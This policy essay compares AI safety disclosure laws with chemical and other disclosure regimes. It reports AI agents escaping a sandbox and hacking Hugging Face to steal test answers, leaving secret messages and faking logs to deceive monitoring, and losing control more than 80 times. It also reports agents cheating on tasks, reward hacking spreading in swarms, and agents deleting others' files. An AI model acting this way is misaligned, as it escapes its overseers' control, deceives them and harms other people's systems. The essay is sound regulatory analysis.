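| Detail of the test | How publication could cause harm | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer tested for the danger, and the overall result | Tells attackers that the model may be worth trying | Everyone |
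| Number of attempts and the testers' skill | Suggests how persistent an attacker must be | Everyone, perhaps in rounded figures |
| Exact test questions | Future models may train on them, which would spoil the test | Regulators and outside evaluators |
| Which steps of an attack the model helps with most | Shows an attacker where to use it | Regulators and outside evaluators |
| Prompts that defeated the safeguards | Lets others copy them | Regulators and outside evaluators, then everyone once they no longer work |
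| The model's full answers | May contain instructions for a weapon | As few people as possible |

Some of these secrets can become safe to publish after a short time. A chemical company can't easily move its tanks once their location is public, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can often block a successful prompt within days. Researchers could then publish the prompt and let others check the fix. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't repair their copies, so the prompt may stay dangerous for years.

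Combining results creates the problem that Bean and Kolodny describe. A table showing how often each company's safeguards fail would help a hospital choose a supplier, but it would also show an attacker which model to try first. That risk is a reason to withhold the prompts that got past the safeguards. It is a weak reason to withhold the failure rates, because a determined attacker can try several models in an afternoon, while a hospital would struggle to run a reliable test of its own.

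### What the AI laws let companies withhold

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework and transparency reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause.

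These laws give companies much more discretion than EPCRA does. EPCRA lets a company hide one kind of fact, while SB 53 lets a developer redact any passage that meets one of the law's grounds. A chemical company sends EPA the secret and its reasons for withholding it, but an AI developer keeps the unredacted document. The public also can't petition for a review under SB 53. The attorney general could investigate a suspicious redaction, but would first have to suspect it without seeing the missing text.

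Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier example, finds that its model helps novices with four of the six steps of a biological attack. It could reasonably hide which four. But it might also hide the number, writing only that the model "provides some assistance" and that it had removed details for public safety. Readers could not tell whether the model helped with one step or all six. The ban on misleading statements might cover an extreme case, but a rule requiring companies to always publish the overall result would be clearer.

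The incident reports and internal-risk summaries that developers file with California stay confidential, but the state's Office of Emergency Services can share the incident reports with the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and other state agencies. It must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Because the office will hold sensitive information from every large developer, its files could become a target for spies.

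Neither state gives outsiders anything like the treating doctor's right to learn a chemical's name. If a model helped someone make a toxin, a hospital might urgently need to know what instructions the model gave. Neither law would let the hospital demand them, though the developer would have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it knew of an imminent danger to life. Legislators could copy the chemical rule almost word for word, requiring disclosure first and a confidentiality agreement afterwards.

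### Who sees the full version?

Tiered disclosure gives the public a summary and lets regulators or vetted experts see the detail. Jackson and colleagues recommend it for AI risk models, which are structured estimates of how a disaster could happen and how likely it is. These models are particularly hard to publish in full because the details that help regulators prevent a disaster could also help an attacker cause one. In a fault tree, for example, a method from nuclear engineering, analysts start with a disaster and work backwards to find the combinations of failures that could cause it, including the shortest route to it.

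The public could still get a useful summary. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind them. A developer might publish the band and its assumption that the safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. If later tests showed that they stopped only 95 per cent, five times as many dangerous requests would get through, and anyone could ask why the developer had not raised its risk estimate, without needing to see the requests themselves.

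The chemical reading rooms show how the middle tier can fail. The law let people see the scenarios there, but few went, and by 2003 EPA had still not finished the rules for giving qualified researchers a database. A tier for experts helps the public only if the experts get access and can report what they find.

AI companies have recently started to provide such access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Its other evaluators get less access. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works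 within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements address part of the problem that the state laws leave open, because someone outside the company sees the full version. An evaluator who has read the hidden passages can say whether the published conclusion is fair. METR may tell the public more than bank examiners do, since examiners usually keep their findings confidential. But the evaluators need the companies' permission, whereas bank examiners have government authority. An evaluator that expects to lose access over a harsh report may soften the report, even if the company never threatens this.

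Anthropic also still controls the redactions. It decides what counts as "narrow," so a redaction could remove one working prompt or the most worrying result, and readers cannot check which. A delay can matter as much, since a report that arrives ten weeks late may describe a model that few people still use. The evaluators probably cannot rely on SB 53's whistleblower protections, which cover a developer's own employees.

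A regulator could follow EPCRA and require companies to file the unredacted report with a written reason for each deletion. Anyone could ask officials to review a deletion, and officials would decide disputed cases. The evaluator could state in a sentence whether the deletions changed the report's overall message. Each deletion could also have an expiry date. For example, a prompt withheld in March because it still worked would become public in June unless the company showed that it was still dangerous.

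## How do the AI laws measure up against what made disclosure work?

Some disclosure laws treat public access to information as an end in itself. Others aim to change what companies do by making them publish specific, comparable facts that identifiable people will act on. Mary Graham, who co-wrote the TRI study, and her colleagues Archon Fung and David Weil call the second approach targeted transparency. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) explains that it works through an "action cycle". People have to see the facts, understand them and use them in a decision. The company then has to notice that people are choosing differently and respond by reducing the danger. Journalists and campaigners can help by simplifying complicated data, for example into a ranking.

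Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County complete the cycle. Since 1997, restaurants have had to display an A, B or C in the front window. Inspectors determine the grade with a 100-point checklist, deducting points for problems such as rodent droppings and unsafe food storage. Diners see the grade as they are deciding where to eat, and managers know that a C will drive customers away. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) cites research suggesting that hygiene improved and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

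Many other policies do much worse. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 American and international policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its readers. Partial disclosure can even do harm. For example, a hospital that must report only some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others or turn away high-risk patients. Readers may also have different goals from lawmakers. Nutrition labels were supposed to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight, so they counted calories and paid too little attention to saturated fat.

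These findings imply six tests for a disclosure law:

- Common measure: do companies report the danger in the same unit or on the same scale?
- Comparability: do they all measure it under the same conditions, so that readers can rank them?
- Verification: does anyone outside the company check the facts?
- Users able to act: can the people who get the information do something that the company will notice?
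- Penalties: does a false or missing report cost a company more than an honest one?
- Revision: does somebody update the rules as the technology changes and companies find loopholes?

### The first year under California's law

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force during 2026, so most of the evidence comes from California.

The first dispute began in February, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The framework calls for such models to have extra safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these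 safeguards.

OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. It said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

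Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. Under SB 53, whether OpenAI had followed the wording of its framework became a legal question. But OpenAI itself had written the rule, interpreted it and run the tests that determined whether it applied.

A much more serious case followed in July. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission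 Local, a San Francisco news site.

In the state's view, OpenAI did not have to report the attack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why it might not have. The attack injured nobody and did limited damage, so it could count as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. In July it was still unclear whether they had hidden anything from the company.

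Later evidence makes the state's conclusion more doubtful. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, much like the deleted logs in the Larkfield example. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it does. The main uncertainty is therefore whether the attack also showed materially increased catastrophic risk, as the definition requires, which OpenAI has to judge first.

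The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to explain it. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and none of these triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

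Officials responded mostly with older laws. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 other states sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records and stop such tests (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They suggested that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI in mid-November.

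California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored its own internal policies and refused to give investigators details of every incident it knew about. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims. The caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

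It is hard to say how well other companies have complied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state has not published any incident summaries yet because the first annual report is due in 2027.

The best independent baseline is Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on whether they disclose particular facts about their models. Ten of its indicators cover training data, including the data's size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The latest edition came out just before SB 53 took effect and covered 13 companies. Their average score had fallen over the previous year, and only three regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters, a California news organisation. The next edition may show whether the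 law reversed that decline.

At least one case suggests that a company's danger thresholds can affect what it does. In August, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI was already under investigation over the Hugging Face attack, so it had other reasons to be careful.

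### How the laws score

None of the four laws passes more than two of the tests, and SB 53 does not fully pass any. These ratings are judgements, and the New York and Illinois ratings are based on what the laws require, since neither has taken effect.

| Test | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common measure | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails: standard form omits dangers |
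| Comparability | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly: regulators can compare reports, the public mostly can't |
| Verification | Fails: no routine checks | Fails: no routine checks | Partly: audits from 2028 | Passes: regulators can judge the safety work itself |
| Users able to act | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly: mainly regulators |
| Penalties | Partly: up to $1 million | Partly: up to $3 million | Partly: up to $3 million | Passes: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
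| Revision | Partly: yearly review | Passes: state office can write rules | Partly: audits look for gaps | Partly: Commission can change the computing threshold |

TRI reports may be inaccurate, but they are all in pounds. California did not try to set a common measure for AI disclosures in SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

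The closest thing to a common measure in the 2026 record is the count of more than 80 losses of control from Bonta's investigation. By itself, it is of little use for comparing OpenAI with its rivals. If one company lost control of its agents 80 times in 400,000 test runs and another did so 10 times in 10,000, the first would have eight times as many incidents but a lower rate, one in 5,000 against one in 1,000. A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more incidents than one that rarely looks. A useful count would need a shared definition of losing control, the number of runs and some description of the monitoring.

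Weil and colleagues say that policymakers should look for other tools when there is no agreed measure, when a risk is hard to communicate or when agencies can't oversee the system. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition and arguably the other two. That does not make disclosure useless, because a legal limit on how dangerous a model may be would need a measure too. But regulators could require specific precautions without first agreeing how to measure catastrophic risk. For example, they could require a developer to check that a test environment is isolated and to have people watching it.

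Each company also defines its own risk categories, so readers can't compare them directly. OpenAI's framework has a category for "high" cybersecurity risk, but another developer could set a different threshold for "high." Outside groups provide some comparisons. Besides Stanford's index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, rates nine AI companies twice a year. But Stanford's index measures openness, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing a dangerous model.

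Illinois has the strongest verification of the three states because of its audits, but only the EU's AI Office can judge whether the safety work is good enough. In California and New York, outsiders depend on whatever access a company offers, and the METR and Redwood investigation shows how limited that access can be. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have more access, but no law guarantees it.

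Investors have more reason than the public to act on what AI developers disclose. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C grade gets the full benefit of avoiding illness. A hospital that switches to a safer AI developer pays the full cost of switching but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, because a catastrophe could strike anyone. Customers will therefore put less pressure on developers than diners put on restaurants, even if they read and understand every framework. But a disaster or lawsuit could destroy the value of investors' shares.

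Officials could represent everyone else, but the state laws give them little power to act on what they read. If a developer reported a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use, SB 53 would require it to reduce that risk only if it had promised to do so in its framework.

The penalties are better designed than most of the rest of SB 53. They cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company's failure to follow its own framework. But a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The EU's 3 per cent is at least 15 times as much. EPCRA counts each further day of a violation as a new violation, whereas SB 53's penalty section does not specify how to count violations.

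The size of a fine matters little if nobody investigates. In February, Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The investigation of OpenAI suggests that California is willing to enforce the law against a leading developer, but also shows how much effort one case takes.

The provisions for revising the AI laws may be their most promising part. Weil and colleagues found that some disclosure systems improve over time while others decay into expensive paperwork. Systems tend to improve when a group of users defends them, or when companies find that disclosure gives them an advantage. Crises can also help, as they did with corporate financial reporting. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, according to McGuireWoods (2025), but the legislature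 has to adopt them. New York's new office can write some rules itself, which should let it close loopholes faster.

The Hugging Face attack exposed such a loophole within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI, which had fought California's stricter 2024 bill, then publicly asked the state to strengthen SB 53. A company may want stricter rules because it expects its rivals to have the same problems and wants those rivals to have to disclose them too.

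### Is transparency enough?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, calls SB 53 a good first step but argues that it would be inadequate as a federal law. It makes four criticisms:

- nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments;
- the law sets no minimum for what those commitments must contain;
- a federal version would be hard to update;
- the government would have no power to respond to an emergency.

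ARI says that under SB 53, a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) makes a related argument about laws that require AI companies to describe their training data. It identifies three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's goal and the facts it requires. For example, a writer who wants to know whether a company trained a model on a particular book needs to search the training data, but the law requires only a general summary. The enforcement gap is between what companies must disclose and what anyone can check. A model may have memorised a book without ever reproducing it, and questioning the model cannot reveal whether people consented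 to the use of their data. The impact gap is between publishing a fact and changing what anyone does.

These researchers don't oppose transparency, and one of them, Rishi Bommasani, was a lead author of the report that shaped SB 53. Their paper concerns training data, but all three gaps also apply to catastrophic risk. SB 53 aims to prevent disasters but requires only a summary of the company's own assessments. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the company ran those assessments properly, and readers may have no way to act on what they learn.

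The best reply to both sets of critics is that courts can measure a company against its published commitments. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) illustrates this with a lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to give regulators a fuller account. When investors sued, the court compared the two accounts and found the difference large enough for key claims to go ahead.

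The court also ruled that investors could not sue over Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless", because the phrase could mean simply that nobody was sitting behind the wheel. It could test whether the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", since that term has a technical definition. Courts could treat claims in AI frameworks the same way. They could check whether "outside experts test every model for biological risks before release", but "we take safety seriously" is too vague to be false.

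This reply is strongest against the complaints about checking and enforcement. The Midas Project made its accusation within about a week of the model's release, using only OpenAI's public documents. Bonta's complaint similarly compares what OpenAI told the public about its test environments with what happened in them. Executives may also find it harder to plead ignorance. Pao and colleagues note that Connecticut now requires large frontier developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk, which investors could later use to argue that the recipients knew of a danger.

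Disclosures can also give regulators information to act on. A 1975 law made American banks publish data about their mortgage lending, which now includes the race and income of borrowers. Early figures suggested discrimination, and regulators can now consider the data when banks ask to merge. The TRI seems to have worked similarly, by giving states the figures they needed to set pollution targets. Regulators could use AI frameworks to find the best existing precautions and then require all developers to adopt them.

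ARI proposes much the same sequence in its federal blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Developers would keep publishing frameworks, but a regulator would set minimum standards based partly on what the best companies already do, and government examiners would check both the frameworks and the companies' conduct. ARI therefore objects to stopping at transparency. Its concern about updating laws also applies less to the states, since ARI acknowledges that California could amend SB 53 much more easily than Congress could amend a federal law.

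Liability is a much weaker answer to the other criticisms. A company that publishes a truthful but useless summary breaks no promise, so the specification gap remains. A lawsuit can punish a company after an accident and may deter others, but it usually takes too long to stop a dangerous model that is already running. A catastrophe could also cost far more than a company could pay in damages.

Liability might even lead companies to promise less. Pao and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, advise AI companies to use plain, non-technical language in public because courts are less likely to test it against a definition. The Future of Life Institute found in its most recent ratings that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Nobody has shown that the new laws caused this, and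 competition is at least as plausible a cause. But under SB 53, a company with an ambitious framework has more promises to break than one with a modest framework. Minimum standards like those ARI proposes would reduce that disadvantage, because no company could avoid liability by promising almost nothing.

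## What could a company be made to disclose about a catastrophe that has not happened?

A paint factory can report how many pounds of toluene evaporated last year, but AI developers asked for their annual number of catastrophes could all truthfully report zero. Readers would learn little about the risk from those reports. If five developers had each gone three years without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 18 per cent for each company (0.82<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.05).

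A company can report on the conditions that come before a disaster. Union Carbide could have disclosed that safety equipment at Bhopal was out of service without estimating the probability of a leak. An AI developer could disclose test results, safeguard failures, near misses, how it uses unreleased models, its arguments that a model is safe, and what its leaders think the risk is. These differ in how well a company can measure them, whether outsiders can compare and check them, and whether anyone can act on them.

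### Test results

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models, on 1 December 2026. It includes a cheating rate for 20 models, the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

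Gray Swan itself tests every model on the same tasks, and a company choosing an agent can use the results immediately. None of the state AI laws requires anything as easy to compare.

Small differences between models' cheating scores mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Models with the same average score can also cheat in different patterns. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. A customer could avoid using the first model for the one task it cheats on, but could not predict when the second would cheat.

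The rate of cheating found also depends on the test and on who looks for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit of 22 models on hacking tasks for the security company Dreadnode, found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts, or about 15 per cent of all attempts. An earlier NIST audit of the Cybench hacking tasks had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of the logs. In the Dreadnode study, stern instructions not to cheat cut the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, so a developer that ran its own test could get a better score by adding a few sentences to the prompt.

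NIST cautions that its cheating figures reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to make detection more reliable by building into the tasks ways to cheat that software can recognise automatically. This reduces reliance on human or AI judges, although an agent might still cheat in a way nobody planned for.

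Even an accurate cheating rate is not a direct measure of catastrophic risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran pre-release tests on GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that came top of Gray Swan's ranking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two previous OpenAI models. AISI simulated every action and switched off the filters that would normally block attacks, so the result describes what the model tries to do, and a customer would face a lower risk.

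Agents may also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and scores for agents working alone could miss that kind of danger.

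Outsiders also need to know who does the testing. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but sells private ones to developers. It keeps its questions secret to prevent models from training on them, so readers can't inspect them. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 38 per cent of the evaluator's revenue in 2025 came from donations by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard Transluce follows has loopholes, such as not covering pending job offers. A company that discloses an outside test should therefore also disclose its ties to the tester.

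### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by their models' perplexity, which OpenAI has tracked privately since at least 2019. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first of two main stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

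To calculate perplexity, researchers first average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. This average is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gave the right fragment a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/4 in another, its loss would be about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8. Its predictions were then as uncertain, on average, as a choice between 2.8 equally likely fragments.

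OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead OpenAI, argued for such limits in an essay on 30 November, without naming an outside verifier.

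*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the perplexity figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. OpenAI published them anyway, which makes it harder for other developers to argue that competition rules out doing the same. The article also quotes METR's comment that perplexity is a better guide than computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. Coverage under the state AI laws still depends on how much computing power a developer uses.

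Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. One is that loss does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

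Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily game the measure by making the loss look worse without making the model weaker. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which a developer could surely build. It would be terrible at predicting text that contains a Z. Suppose its loss would otherwise be 0.76, one fragment in 100 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those fragments a probability of one in a million. Its loss would then be about 0.89, close to the 0.904 of GPT-4o, a much older model.

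Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The two companies' figures aren't comparable yet, because each company tests on its own code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than the other's. Pachocki had acknowledged this problem and another, that the measure misses progress made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write an argument that a model is safe.

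Perplexity seems more promising as a disclosure than as a limit, because a company has less reason to distort a number that does not restrict it. A regulator could make the figures comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring per character, since models divide text into fragments differently. But the figures would only describe how capable a model was after pretraining. The public would also need to know what the finished model could do and how well its safeguards worked.

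### Safeguard failures and near misses

Gray Swan measures safeguards by how often an attempt to get help with a weapon succeeds. For chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and 69 per cent with Neon. Faisal reports that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the real chances may be higher. A company should therefore publish the success rate for persistent attackers as well as the rate per attempt.

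People outside a company can check its claims about how well a model's safeguards resist attack if they can use the model. In November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models in one of Gray Swan's public competitions, and 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Outsiders can't check how long a company took to fix a weakness without seeing its records.

Near misses are hard to count because a company finds only those it looks for. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its authority and behaved deceptively. It also highlights incidents that came close to meeting the requirements for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission. Grading incidents by how close they came to disaster is more informative than counting them.

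Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of them negligible or minor and only 121 severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a popular product will attract more of them than an obscure one.

A regulator could define a near miss as any event in which an agent gets past a safeguard meant to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not anyone is hurt. The company would report which safeguard failed, what stopped the agent and how long staff took to notice. The Hugging Face attack would have counted as a near miss as soon as the agents left their isolated test environment.

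### Unreleased models and safety arguments

Some of the most useful facts a company could disclose about a model it uses internally are simple, such as whether the model's agents can start a training run, or change the software that monitors them, without a person's approval. An inspector could check this in an afternoon, and a regulator could then tell the company to restrict the agents' access.

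Kaplan also wants developers to track how much AI speeds up AI research and how well models can evade monitoring. The speed-up is hard to measure. A company could time its engineers on similar tasks with and without AI, but it might choose tasks likely to give the result it wants, and saving time on coding may not speed up the research as a whole by much.

A safety argument, often called a safety case, sets out why a company believes a model is safe enough to use in particular conditions. It is the hardest item to compare across companies, because each writes its own. But most safety arguments depend on a few assumptions that outsiders could examine. Suppose a company argues that its monitoring will stop an agent from sabotaging research, provided the monitor catches at least 95 per cent of attempts. If the monitor catches 57 of 60 attempts in a test, it meets that threshold exactly, but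 the confidence interval runs from about 86 to 99 per cent. A regulator could ask for a larger test before accepting the argument.

How a company tests its monitor also matters, because a monitor tested only on attempts it had already caught would get a perfect score even if it missed others. AISI treats its estimates of cheating as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases.

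### What leaders believe

The state AI laws do not require chief executives to say how likely they think a catastrophe is.

One argument for requiring a company to disclose its own estimate of the risk is that the public shares the danger while shareholders get the profits. If a chief executive privately expected a 10 per cent chance of disaster and carried on, voters might reasonably want to know that when they decide how strictly to regulate the company. A company may also tell the public something different from what it believes, as happened when the plant's doctor played down aldicarb oxime after the leak at Institute.

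The main objection is that leaders have no shared method for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. One may be thinking of human extinction and another of any accident that kills 50 people. A risk of 1 per cent a year also seems much less alarming than 15 per cent over 20 years, even though it adds up to 18 per cent over the same period. Factories that report under EPCRA without measurements can base their reasonable estimates on what they bought and sold. Nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from such records, or check the estimate afterwards.

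A duty to disclose beliefs could also leave the public with less information. Dario Amodei has volunteered an estimate of the risk of extinction, but Anthropic's prospectus, where a misleading sentence could lead to a lawsuit, gives none. Other executives would probably also word their answers to avoid giving an estimate if the law made them respond. Some might avoid forming an estimate so that they had nothing to disclose.

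These objections are much weaker for findings than for opinions. A finding is something the company has observed and another person could inspect or try to reproduce, such as a test result or a deleted log. An opinion is a judgement about what the findings mean. The hospitals near Institute needed the chemical's toxicity classification more than anyone's view of how worried to be. American chemical law already makes this distinction in section 8(e), which requires companies to report evidence but not conclusions. A duty limited to findings would also be easier to defend under the First Amendment.

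Some internal documents contain both facts and opinions. Suppose the safety team at Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier examples, tells the board that its model Heron has a 3 per cent chance of escaping the company's control within a year, and the board approves the release. The estimate is an opinion, but it is a fact that the board saw it before approving the release. A law could require companies to give the regulator any estimate they used in such a decision. Companies might then stop writing estimates down, so the law would also have to require an estimate for every release, along with the assumptions behind it.

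It is better to let company leaders choose whether to disclose their personal beliefs about risk. Those who want the public to take their judgement seriously could make forecasts that people can check. Suppose one executive sees a 70 per cent chance that an agent will evade the company's monitoring for more than a week next year, and another sees a 10 per cent chance. If it happens, the first executive's squared error is 0.09 and the second's is 0.81. One forecast proves little, but after 20 or 30 it would be clearer whose judgement was better.

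### Proposals for broader reporting

Bommasani and colleagues, whose June 2025 report for California's governor shaped SB 53, thought policymakers should be able to get evidence before a disaster happens. They count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, alongside observed harms. They propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information to a clear standard and outsiders check it. They also recommend a system for reporting harms after release and legal protection for outside evaluators.

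Bommasani and colleagues also make a less noticed recommendation for "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce knowledge nobody yet has. Requiring companies to run a minimum set of tests would do this, and would give them less reason to avoid looking for dangers. The researchers did not endorse any particular bill. SB 53 adopted their ideas about publication and whistleblowers but did not add routine outside checks.

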